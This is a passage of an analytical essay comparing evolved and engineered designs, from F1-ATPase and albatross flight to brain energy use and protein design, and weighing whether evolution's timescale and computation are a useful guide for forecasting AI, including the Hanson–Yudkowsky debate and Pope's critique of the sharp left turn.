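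$$0.06 \times 1 + 0.94 \times 0.5 = 0.53$$

or 53 per cent of trials. The low score is therefore compatible with a very good detector that most photons fail to trigger. But the result for all trials narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* concludes that the retina gives up this ability in return for finer discrimination between light levels.

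*Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* ranks the eye with the best man-made detectors. The ranking is fair for the smallest signal a rod can register, but not for the share of photons the rod catches. Superconducting detectors catch more than 90 per cent of photons, but work only within a few degrees of absolute zero. A rod works at body temperature and replaces its light-sensitive parts about every ten days. The visual system as a whole works across light levels that differ by a factor of about a billion.

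### The motor that makes ATP

The enzyme ATP synthase makes most of a cell's ATP. Protons flowing through one part of it turn a shaft, and the shaft drives a second part, F1, which makes an ATP molecule for each third of a turn. F1 can also run backwards, breaking down ATP to turn the shaft.

Toyabe and Muneyuki (2012), in *Single molecule thermodynamics of ATP synthesis by F1-ATPase*, fixed single F1 motors to glass, attached tiny plastic beads to their shafts and twisted the beads with an electric field. If $W_{\text{ext}}$ is the work done on the bead in a third of a turn and $Q$ is the heat lost to friction between the bead and the water, the motor receives

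$$W = W_{\text{ext}} - Q$$

Its efficiency is the energy stored in one ATP molecule divided by $W$. The two were nearly equal, even at 50 turns per second, so the efficiency was close to 100 per cent. *Thermodynamic efficiency and mechanochemical coupling of F1-ATPase* (2011) had reported a similar result for the motor running on ATP.

These measurements assume that each third of a turn makes or uses exactly one ATP molecule. Sumi and Klumpp, in *Is F1-ATPase a rotary motor with nearly 100% efficiency?*, built a model in which a strong twist sometimes makes the shaft slip without any chemical reaction. The model fits the earlier data better than one without slipping, and it gives the ATP-driven motor a maximum efficiency of between 40 and 80 per cent. Speed may also affect efficiency. *Modeling work-speed-accuracy trade-offs in a stochastic rotary machine* (2019) points out that the enzyme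 probably makes hundreds of turns per second in living cells, about a hundred times faster than in the experiments that showed high efficiency, although Toyabe and Muneyuki's fastest runs came closer to the speed in cells.

Large electric motors turn more than 95 per cent of their electricity into motion, so evolution has no clear lead in efficiency. It does lead in size and manufacture, since the molecular motor F1 is about ten nanometres across and cells build it from genetic instructions. The efficiency figures for F1 also cover only part of the process that transfers energy from sugar to ATP. The whole process captures only about 40 per cent of the sugar's energy.

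### Albatrosses and aircraft

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared flying animals with aircraft to learn how engineered minds might compare with evolved ones. The group measured both the distance covered per unit of energy and that distance multiplied by the flier's mass (AI Impacts, 2020).

| Flier | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
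|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Gossamer Albatross (human-powered) | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |

The blog post *flights of wonder* summed up the project comparing the energy efficiency of natural and engineered flight as "Evolution mostly won." The monarch butterfly flies furthest per unit of energy, mainly because it weighs about 0.6 grams, though AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) describes the estimates as very rough. When the measure also accounts for mass, the Boeing beats the butterfly but loses to the albatross by a factor of two to eight, according to AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*

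Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, divided the bird's average ground speed, 12 metres per second, by the energy its body uses in flight, 0.05 kilojoules per second, to get 240 metres per kilojoule. This figure leaves out the energy the albatross takes from the wind, which is how it can fly so far.

In 2022 AI Impacts added a solar-powered drone, the Airbus Zephyr S, and reversed its verdict for the measure that includes mass. Zephyr's score was 111.7, about fifty times the albatross's. But AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) reached that number by dividing the length of an entire flight, 56,000 kilometres, by the energy in one full battery. Zephyr runs only on sunlight and recharges its battery to fly at night, according to Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun*. The flight lasted 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. If the battery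 emptied once a night, the score falls to

$$\frac{111.7}{62} \approx 1.8$$

which is about the same as the albatross's. The motors also drew power straight from the solar panels by day, so the true score is probably lower still.

Neither measure counts speed or payload, though a 747 flies about twenty times as fast as an albatross and carries hundreds of people. They also leave out that an albatross finds its own food, heals its injuries and grew from an egg. AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence, partly because none of the fliers was built or bred for these measures alone. The change in scores over time is more useful for the evolutionary argument. Between the Wright Flyer of 1903 and the 747-400 of the late 1980s, engineers raised the score that includes mass about fifteenfold, to within a factor of about four of the best animal's score in the table.

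### The energy cost of thinking

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a single AI processor uses hundreds. That comparison ignores how much each of them gets done. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compared the energy cost of a word instead. People speak about 200 words per minute, so a word costs

$$\frac{20 \text{ watts} \times 60 \text{ seconds}}{200 \text{ words}} = 6 \text{ joules}$$

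Twelve language models running on standard processors used less than the brain's 6 joules. That energy also supports seeing, balancing and keeping the body alive, but a brain can't switch those functions off to save energy.

The language models' advantage depends on serving many people at once. If a processor handles $b$ requests together, the energy for each piece of text is roughly

$$E = m + \frac{k}{b}$$

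where $k$ is the cost of fetching the model's parameters from memory and $m$ is the extra cost of each request. With one user, that user's request bears all of $k$. A brain stores information in the same connections that process it, so it works efficiently for a single user. It also stores far more. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its connections, called synapses, hold 200 to 2,000 times as much information as the memory of the largest of 170 AI processors and systems in a survey.

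People also need little energy to learn. A human body running at 100 watts uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, roughly the energy needed to train a language model with 10 billion parameters. The largest models need far more. But engineers can copy a trained model as often as they like, while every child has to learn from scratch.

Researchers have also compared the brain with computers by operations per joule, and their results depend on what they count as an operation. Olin-Ammentorp counts each signal crossing a synapse as one multiplication. By this count, the brain, with $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses each carrying an average of 0.7 signals per second, performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 systems fall short of that range, but some that use low-precision numbers reach its lower end. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain performs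 50 to 5,000 trillion operations per joule, which would make it about 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as current AI hardware.

These two ranges do not overlap. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) explains that the count is so uncertain because neurons do not do arithmetic, and the timing of their signals and the chemicals around them can matter. It adopts a figure of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second from a 2020 report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith used several methods, including scaling up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, and warned that none of them gives the minimum computing power a mind would need.

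Whether conventional chips can ever match the brain's energy efficiency also depends on how many operations the brain performs. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, uses an estimated ceiling of about $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per joule for these chips at 16-bit precision. If the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, chips at that ceiling would be about six times as efficient as the brain. If it performs $10^{17}$, the top of the range in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, the brain would still be about 17 times as efficient as the chips. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that such comparisons are meaningful only if researchers state their conventions, such as where the system ends and which energy uses they include.

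### How close the brain is to physical limits

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of energy, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain's twenty watts could power about $7 \times 10^{21}$ such erasures per second, or at least ten million for each signal that crosses a synapse. Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain uses about a million times this minimum energy.

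Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* puts it within about a factor of ten. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasures that fail half the time, and reliable ones cost more. Cannell also thinks that a synapse carries out an analog multiplication with roughly 8-bit precision, which needs about 100,000 charged particles to keep the noise down. At $1.6 \times 10^{-20}$ joules per particle and $10^{14}$ multiplications per second, the minimum power is

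$$10^5 \times 1.6 \times 10^{-20} \times 10^{14} \approx 0.16 \text{ watts}$$

With ten times as many multiplications, the minimum power would be 1.6 watts, and Cannell's estimate for the wiring adds 0.1 to 1 watt. If the higher figures are right, the brain uses only about ten times the minimum.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects this analysis. The analysis is weak because it takes the brain's own methods as given, such as representing a number by many charged particles. A device that did the same job by other methods might need much less energy. Two physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed also doubt that the brain is near the limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel points out that nerves use far more energy than Landauer's minimum even on a simple signal to kick a leg. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert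 January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert expects a neuron sending a single bit to be very far from the limit.

Cannell may be right that evolution left little energy to save in a machine built like a brain, but that does not make the brain close to the best possible machine for thinking. This distinction matters for what happens after AI matches people. Cannell argues that if brains are near the physical limit of energy efficiency, hardware will have little room left to improve by then, but that if they use a million times more energy than the limit requires, computers could keep getting cheaper to run for decades.

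### When people can improve on evolution

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, proposed a test for changes to the human body. If a change would be such an improvement, why have people not already evolved that way? They accept three kinds of answer:

- The trade-offs have changed. Storing fat was useful when food was scarce, but it is less useful now.
- People want something that selection does not favour. Contraception is an obvious case.
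- Evolution could not reach the solution. No animal could grow a titanium skeleton, however useful it might be.

The gene variant that causes sickle-cell anaemia shows how the test works. One copy protects against malaria, while two cause a dangerous blood disease. Where malaria is common, everyone would ideally have exactly one copy. But when both parents have one copy, each child has a one in four chance of inheriting two and the same chance of inheriting none. Selection cannot fix this, because it follows from how parents pass on genes. Parents can avoid it with genetic screening, so the proposal to give everyone one copy passes the test. Where there is no malaria, the trade-off has also changed, and the best number of copies is zero.

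All three answers apply to intelligence. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, note that the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and 60 per cent in newborns. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal, and a data centre faces neither constraint. There was little selection pressure for skill at written mathematics, which people now value highly, and evolution probably could not have produced fast silicon chips to assist the brain. So there is no good reason to treat human intelligence as an upper limit.

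But the test does not show that human intelligence is easy to reach. Enhancement modifies an existing system, which Bostrom and Sandberg compare to fitting new wheels to a car, while AI researchers have to design the whole system.

Bostrom and Sandberg think the common feeling that nature usually knows best is partly right. Evolution has produced systems more complex than anything engineers have made, and people understand them poorly. Even medicine, which mostly tries to repair the body rather than improve it, often fails. When nobody can explain why a seemingly useful change hasn't evolved, the change may have a hidden drawback. Bostrom and colleagues mention that mice engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain.

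Powell and Buchanan objected that the test assumes evolution finds the best possible design. Bostrom and colleagues replied that the test is meant to find cases where evolution fails to do so, and that overrating evolution would only make people too cautious. Their warning applies less to a machine that engineers build from scratch, which has no old biological arrangements to upset. It still applies to anyone who copies part of the brain and leaves out the rest. Sleep, for example, helps people retain what they have learned, even though it looks like a waste of a third of the day.

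### Three ways to make a protein

Proteins allow a much closer comparison of evolved and engineered designs than eyes and cameras, which differ in many ways, because natural evolution, laboratory evolution and computer design all produce the same kind of object, a chain of amino acids.

Blind search can be very fast when trials are quick and mutations fall in the right gene. In directed evolution, biologists mutate a gene, test the resulting proteins, keep the best and repeat. The mutations are as blind as natural ones, but the experimenter chooses the goal and sets the pace. In 2025 Christian Diercks, Peter Schultz and colleagues described T7-ORACLE, a system in which bacteria copy one chosen gene with about 100,000 times the usual error rate. In less than a week, the team evolved versions of an antibiotic-resistance enzyme that let bacteria survive up to 5,000 times the original dose.

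Computer design has taken longer to mature. One of its standard tests is the Kemp elimination, a simple reaction that no known natural enzyme evolved to catalyze. David Baker's laboratory designed the first artificial enzymes for it in 2008, but they were weak. In 2013 Rebecca Blomberg, Donald Hilvert and colleagues reported that 17 rounds of directed evolution had improved a later design. In 2025 Dina Listov, Sarel Fleishman and colleagues designed a good enzyme entirely by computer, without directed evolution. The table compares the 2013 and 2025 enzymes with a typical natural enzyme working on its own reaction. The last column measures how well an enzyme works when its starting material is scarce.

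| Enzyme | Reactions per second | Efficiency (per molar per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical natural enzyme | about 10 | about 100,000 |
| Directed evolution (2013) | 700 | 230,000 |
| Computer design (2025) | 30 | more than 100,000 |

Designers took 17 years to get from the first weak enzymes to one as good as an ordinary natural enzyme, and the best enzyme in this table still came from blind search in the laboratory. But that search started from a computer design, and the 2025 design used pieces of natural protein backbones.

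Designers have done better with binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. Keefe and Szostak found that about one random protein in 100 billion binds ATP. In 2025 Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues reported that 10 to 100 per cent of the binders they tested from their program BindCraft worked, depending on the target. The same year, the company Chai Discovery reported using its model Chai-2 to design antibodies for 52 targets, with at most 20 designs for each. About 16 per cent of the designs bound, half the targets got at least one working antibody, and the process took about two weeks. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the targets and the standards for success differ.

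The immune system takes about two weeks to produce good antibodies against a new infection, using mutation and selection among enormous numbers of cells. Chai-2 took about as long with only a handful of trials per target, but it failed on half the targets, and its antibodies still had to be tested inside a body.

### "500 million years of evolution"

In January 2025, Thomas Hayes and colleagues at the company EvolutionaryScale published *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*. Their model, ESM3, was trained to fill in missing parts of proteins, much as other language models are trained to predict text. The researchers prompted it to design a new green fluorescent protein, a type of protein that makes some jellyfish and corals glow. The best design from the first batch was about fifty times dimmer than natural ones. Starting from that design, ESM3 produced a second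 batch, which included a protein about as bright as natural ones, named esmGFP.

The protein esmGFP has 229 amino acids, and 96 of them differ from those in the most similar fluorescent protein known, so the two are 58 per cent identical. Hayes and colleagues converted this difference into years using fluorescent proteins from corals and their relatives. Biologists have estimated when those species separated, so the researchers could work out how similarity between the proteins declines with time. On that scale, esmGFP is more than 500 million years from its nearest natural relative.

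ESM3 did not simulate evolution in the ordinary sense, because it had no populations, generations or competition between variants. The figure of 500 million years measures how different the proteins are, and is a poor guide to how long evolution would need to make such a protein if selection favoured it. Corals were under no pressure to make their fluorescent proteins as different as possible. Many of the differences probably built up by genetic drift, while selection removed changes that impaired fluorescence.

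In 2016, Karen Sarkisyan, Fyodor Kondrashov and colleagues found that half of the variants of a jellyfish fluorescent protein with only four random mutations did not glow at all. The protein language model ESM3 produced a glowing version with far more changes, after its makers had tested fewer than 200 designs. Blind mutation would have had practically no chance of making that many changes at once and keeping the glow.

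ESM3 found a new fluorescent protein much faster than evolution probably would have, but it did so by learning from evolution's results, as language models learn from human writing. It trained on about 2.8 billion natural proteins, which are the survivors of a far larger number of failed variants. Hayes and colleagues also gave it the amino acids and part of the structure that a natural fluorescent protein uses to produce its glow. The result is good evidence that engineers can quickly extend what evolution has produced, but much weaker evidence that they could have quickly produced the original proteins themselves.

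## Whether evolution is a fair comparison for building AI

Language models, like ESM3, get much of their ability from work that their makers did not do. A company can train one in a few months, but the research behind the training method took decades, and the knowledge in the training text took people thousands of years to develop. Any estimate of how many times faster engineers are than evolution depends on which of these periods we count.

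### Two levels and three stages

Biological intelligence develops on two levels. Natural selection changes genomes over many generations, and each animal learns during its own life. A language model develops in three stages. First, researchers look for good network designs and training methods. A training run then adjusts the model's parameters. Finally, the trained model picks up information from its prompt (the text a user gives it) without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning.

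People match them up differently because there are two levels on one side and three stages on the other. The table is based on four assumptions: animals have had brains for 600 million years, research on neural networks began in 1943 with the first mathematical model of a neuron, a training run lasts three months, and a person takes 20 years to grow up.

| Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of learning in a lifetime | AI's time against 600 million years | AI's time against 20 years |
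|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training run | 80 years | 3 months |
| Training run | In-context learning | 3 months | Seconds to hours |
| Research and training run | In-context learning | 80 years | Seconds to hours |

Building AI is about 7 million times faster than evolution if we include the time spent on research, and about 2.4 billion times faster if we count only the training run.

Whether training is compared to childhood or to evolution also affects how efficient it looks. In *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that Meta's model Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone who heard 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 160,000 years to hear that much. Training is extremely inefficient if it corresponds to childhood, but the amount is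 less surprising if it corresponds to evolution, because natural selection also drew on the lives of an enormous number of animals.

### The genomic bottleneck

It is tempting to treat a trained model's parameters as its genome, since both are what a long process of improvement leaves behind. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gave a calculation that counts against this. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and at least $10^{14}$ connections. Naming the neuron at the far end of one connection takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

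$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

The human genome holds 750 megabytes, or $6 \times 10^9$ bits. A list of every connection in the human brain would be about 600,000 times too long to fit, even if the genome contained nothing else. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

A small animal's genome has room to list every connection in its nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so the list would take about 7 kilobytes, and its genome can hold about 25 megabytes. Larger animals have too many connections to list, so their genomes have to contain rules for growing a brain. A short rule can specify many connections. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would specify a grid of any size, although a brain wired this way would not be very useful.

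The factor of 600,000 therefore applies to arbitrary wiring, but real brains are wired more regularly. In *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues (2022) treated the problem as compression that loses some detail. They compressed several standard artificial networks by factors of hundreds or more, and the restored networks could still perform well before any further training.

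Rules of this kind can produce specific behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. But many innate abilities are closer to a framework for learning. Rats are born with a tendency to form maps of their surroundings, but each rat has to learn the map of the place it lives.

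A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much as the human genome's 750 megabytes. Some small models would fit into the same space as the genome, but their parameters still differ from it because they are ready to use and already contain facts about the world. A genome has to grow a brain, which then has to learn nearly all its facts. In this respect, a model's parameters are more like the connections in an adult brain.

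Zador suspects that the bottleneck helps. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large as a person's, so people could probably have evolved a larger one. Rules that must fit into a small space are more likely to be general, much as the penalty on connections between genes led to more general results in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulations. The parts of the brain that handle sight and hearing, for instance, have quite similar wiring.

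### Engineers in evolution's place

If the genome does not correspond to the network's parameters, it may correspond to the program that creates and trains the network. Steven Byrnes defends this view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Byrnes argues that training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and that the engineers who write the program play the role that evolution played in shaping the genome.

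Byrnes argued against the idea that people will build AGI the way evolution built the brain. On that view, an automated search does most of the design work, nobody understands the design it finds, and the result can then think and learn without further help from the search. The human brain meets all three conditions. It meets the third because a person can work through a hard question without waiting for more generations of natural selection. Byrnes expected AGI to meet at most two.

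His historical argument is that people invented all the well-known learning algorithms themselves. He thinks this is because automated search works best for programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated for a person to write, such as a program that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer but rest on fairly simple principles.

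Time is another obstacle, because a program that starts with no knowledge may need weeks or months of learning before anyone can tell how good its learning algorithm is. If each trial takes a month and the trials run one after another, ten years allow 120 trials. If each shows only whether the latest version is better than the last, the trials provide at most 120 bits of information. That is enough to adjust a few settings, but probably not to invent a new kind of learning algorithm. By contrast, training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used many gigabytes of information. Byrnes thinks programmers faced with such slow trials would examine each result, form a theory about what went wrong and test it on a smaller scale.

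He also expects automated designs to run slowly. A search that can only arrange matrix multiplications might build a clumsy imitation of computer memory from them, whereas a programmer who knew the design needed memory would use the chip's built-in memory.

If Byrnes is right, the time evolution took to find the brain's learning algorithm is a poor guide to how long people will need, because they search differently. The record since 2021 has only partly supported him. People invented the main network designs and training methods, as he expected. But he doubted that later versions of GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, would become AGI, or that a model with fixed parameters could keep building up new understanding by itself. He called this the weakest part of his case. Language models now do long and difficult work with fixed parameters, and they rely on in-context learning, which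 emerged from training without anyone designing it in detail. Training, an automated search, has therefore done more of the work of finding a learning algorithm than Byrnes expected.

### Pretraining as crude evolution

Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led work on self-driving cars at Tesla, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in the interview with Patel. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, so evolution must have supplied most of what it needs. Engineers do not know how to repeat evolution, but pretraining on internet documents also gives a model a lot to start with. Karpathy thinks the results are very different, and says engineers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because the models learn by imitating people.

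Patel objected that evolution supplies a way to acquire knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy accepted much of this, but replied that during pretraining a model both picks up facts and develops general methods for solving problems and learning from its prompt. He thinks the facts may even get in the way, and would like to find a way to remove many of them while keeping what he calls the "cognitive core".

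The comparison between in-context learning and learning within a lifetime depends on how much a model can take in from a prompt. Patel calculates that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters has about 0.07 bits of parameter storage for each token of its training text but uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token of a prompt, 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, and a model may learn very little from a token that takes up a lot of memory. But they fit Karpathy's observation that models answer questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in the prompt than when it was only in their training text.

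Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks pretraining is an attempt to give a model what both evolution and childhood give a person. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), that evolution "might actually have an edge" over pretraining. His example was a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution gave people emotions that let them judge how well they are doing long before they see the final result, and he was not sure that a model could get this ability from text.

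He also thinks evolution helped people a great deal with sight, hearing and movement. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with excellent vision, and their ancestors had been moving around for hundreds of millions of years. It would be unfair to compare a robot's training time only with those ten hours.

Language, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them in the same way. Since people learn them from far fewer examples than models do, Sutskever concludes that people have a better general method of learning. Evolution must have produced that method too, which gives some support to Patel's view that evolution's main contribution was a learning algorithm. Zador's position is closer to Sutskever's description of pretraining. He argues that training on labelled examples has to supply both what animals inherit and what they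 learn, and that "supervised evolution" might be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

### Why knowledge built up so slowly

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that evolution was slow for a reason that does not apply to AI. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in what AI systems can do. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew enormously in a very short part of evolutionary history.

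Pope's explanation is that most animals' learning disappears when they die. Suppose that a brain makes two small changes to itself every second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each brain then makes

$$2 \times 20 \times (3.15 \times 10^7) \approx 1.2 \text{ billion}$$

changes in the time that evolution takes to make one. For most of history, almost none of this learning reached the next generation. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, some of it did. If only one part in 10,000 survives, that is still about 120,000 changes per generation, so Pope estimates that culture advances around 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

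The calculation is very rough because it treats a change in one brain as equal to a change in a whole species' genes and assumes the figure of one in 10,000. Some animals, such as songbirds and whales, also learn from their elders. But the general point doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because people went from the first farms to computers in about 400 generations, far too few for natural selection to have redesigned the brain.

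The ability to learn also gave animals little advantage in itself. Zador imagines one species that is born with 98 per cent of its adult abilities and another that is born with 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. If they end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when conditions change too quickly for instincts to adapt. So an animal that learns as well as people do took a long time to evolve partly because selection did little to favour learning, and that time is a poor measure of how hard such an animal is to design.

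Developers put most of their computing power into training, and use small models to choose good settings before a large run. They do not run billions of steps of learning, delete the result and then make one small change to the program. Pope concludes that AI has no hidden store of wasted learning like the one culture released. He thinks AI could still advance very quickly, for example if AI systems do AI research, but that evolution provides no evidence for this.

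AI does resemble Pope's animals in one way, because what a model learns from a prompt normally disappears at the end of the session. When Patel suggested that models get the benefits of culture for free, because they can train on the same text or on one another's output, Karpathy only partly agreed. He said in 2025 that models had no culture of their own, and asked why a model couldn't write a book for other models to read. Some AI agents now take a simple step in that direction by keeping notes for later sessions. Sharing such notes could help a lot, but probably by far less than a factor of 100,000, since models already start with so much of what people have written down.

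### The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether evolution, brains and human culture form a series that people can use to forecast AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. One practical question was whether a single AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

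Hanson saw long periods of steady growth that ended when a faster kind of growth appeared. He counted four of these changes: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. From this pattern he estimated that another change was likely within a century and that the economy would then double in a week to a month, instead of years.

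Yudkowsky replied that extending a trend is risky when its causes are about to change. Computer chips had improved at a steady rate for decades, but they were designed by human engineers who all thought at about the same speed. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the work, he saw no reason to expect the old rate to continue. He thought it was better to study the causes and draw loose conclusions, such as that progress should speed up, than to calculate a precise doubling time from a trend.

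In the post "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson rejected the choice between superficial comparisons and deep causes. Every comparison leaves out some details, and which details to keep depends on the question. A hammer's length and the weight of its head matter for predicting how hard it will hit, but someone who wants to hang it on a wall cares about its colour and texture. Hanson wanted to predict the effects of machine intelligence using concepts from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested on other cases.

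Yudkowsky answered in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) that people need a reason for grouping things together. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. One could also predict it from how a chemical in hemlock stops nerves from controlling muscles, even if nobody had ever drunk the poison. Yudkowsky thought that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one group came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion.

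Hanson reasonably replied that Yudkowsky's own account of the causes was new and untested. Yudkowsky believed that the greatest accelerations came from new processes of improvement, such as natural selection and human culture, and the next greatest from inventions like sex, writing and science. When Hanson checked this against history, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans had. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers.

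Both criticisms are fair. Four events give only three intervals to compare, and Hanson himself saw a 25–50% chance that the series would not continue. But a story about causes can also be wrong, as Yudkowsky's record shows. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), he criticized people who hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence, including those who wanted to evolve it on a huge computer. He accepted that evolving it would eventually work, but thought it might take a computer the size of the Moon. He was just as dismissive of neural networks whose workings nobody understood. Researchers later built powerful AI from such networks, and they understood how to train a network much better than they understood what it learned.

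Yudkowsky was still right that a comparison is sound only if whatever produced the result in one case is also present in the other. Evolution's pace depended on the length of a generation, the small amount of information in each birth or death, and the loss of learning when animals died. Training a neural network has none of these limits, so the 600 million years are not an estimate of how long AI should take. The same standard applies to one of Yudkowsky's own arguments. He doubted that each further improvement in AI would need exponentially more effort, because steady selection on human ancestors had not needed exponentially more time for each improvement. This supports his doubt only if programs resemble brains in this respect, and he acknowledged that such comparisons support rough conclusions at best.

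If the cause of the human jump is absent from AI, forecasters should not use that jump as evidence about AI, but Pope goes too far when he suggests that they should not mention evolution at all. Selection and gradient descent share some features, such as a tendency to fit accidental details of past examples, and evidence about one can be useful for understanding the other in those respects. The claim that machines can be intelligent at all depends on even less similarity, because it only requires that no law of physics restricts intelligence to things that evolved.

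### What models inherit from people

Current language models did not repeat evolution's search from the beginning, because they learned from text written by people. Sutskever describes this text as the world "projected by people onto text". Those people had evolved brains, eyes and hands, and they drew on what earlier generations had discovered. A model can learn calculus from textbooks without rediscovering it, and can learn which fruits are edible without any animal eating the poisonous ones again.

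Byrnes points out that early humans had little reason to share ideas when nobody was listening, and little reason to listen when nobody was sharing any. This may have delayed culture until long after brains were capable of it. AI developers can skip this delay because the ideas already exist.

Programs can sometimes learn without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and a computer can play a game in seconds. Nobody has an equally fast and reliable test for general intelligence, and the developers of the leading general-purpose models begin with human text.

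Saying that engineers are billions of times better than evolution at designing intelligence gives them credit for work that evolution and earlier generations did. But this inherited work can fairly be counted as a reason to expect engineers to build human-level AI soon, because the text exists and they are free to use it.

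## Turning evolution's time and computation into AI forecasts

On 9 October 1903, ten weeks before the first aeroplane flew, a New York Times editorial used the evolution of birds to estimate how long people would need to build one. A flying machine by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had just crashed into the Potomac River, and the editorial called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco". According to IFLScience, the writer saw no reason to expect scientists to achieve quickly, with worse materials, what had taken birds innumerable generations.

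The calculation came 69 days before the Wright brothers flew. A bird that started with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become a good flier, and one that started with no wings might need ten thousand. So mathematicians and mechanics, working together without a break, might produce a real flying machine in one million to ten million years. Even this estimate depended on their improving the "existing relation between weight and strength in inorganic materials", as quoted in News/Talk 1130's *The Arrogant Prediction* (2022).

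Their first flight lasted only 12 seconds, so it may be fairer to date practical flight to October 1905, when Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles without landing. Even by that date, the forecast's lower figure was about 500,000 times too long. The writer also badly underestimated how long birds took to evolve, and correct figures would have made the forecast even worse.

Any forecast of this kind has the form

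$$\text{engineers' time} = k \times \text{evolution's time}$$

and the evolution of birds gives no information about $k$. The editorial writer set it at 1,000, apparently because metal and wood seemed so much worse than muscle and feather. Better evidence was available from engineering. Langley's unpiloted steam-powered models had flown more than half a mile in 1896, and the Wrights had made hundreds of glides in 1902.

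People who use evolution to argue that AI will come soon think $k$ is far below 1, but they have the same difficulty finding its value. Some of them measure evolution in computation instead of years so they can compare its total with what a computer can do.

### Running a billion years in one

Shulman and Bostrom made such an estimate in 2012 to find out whether computers would soon be able to repeat evolution's search. They left out everything before nervous systems appeared, because computers run on electricity and their designers do not have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. They also counted neurons rather than animals, because testing candidates usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary search, and testing a mind probably means letting a simulated brain develop and learn.

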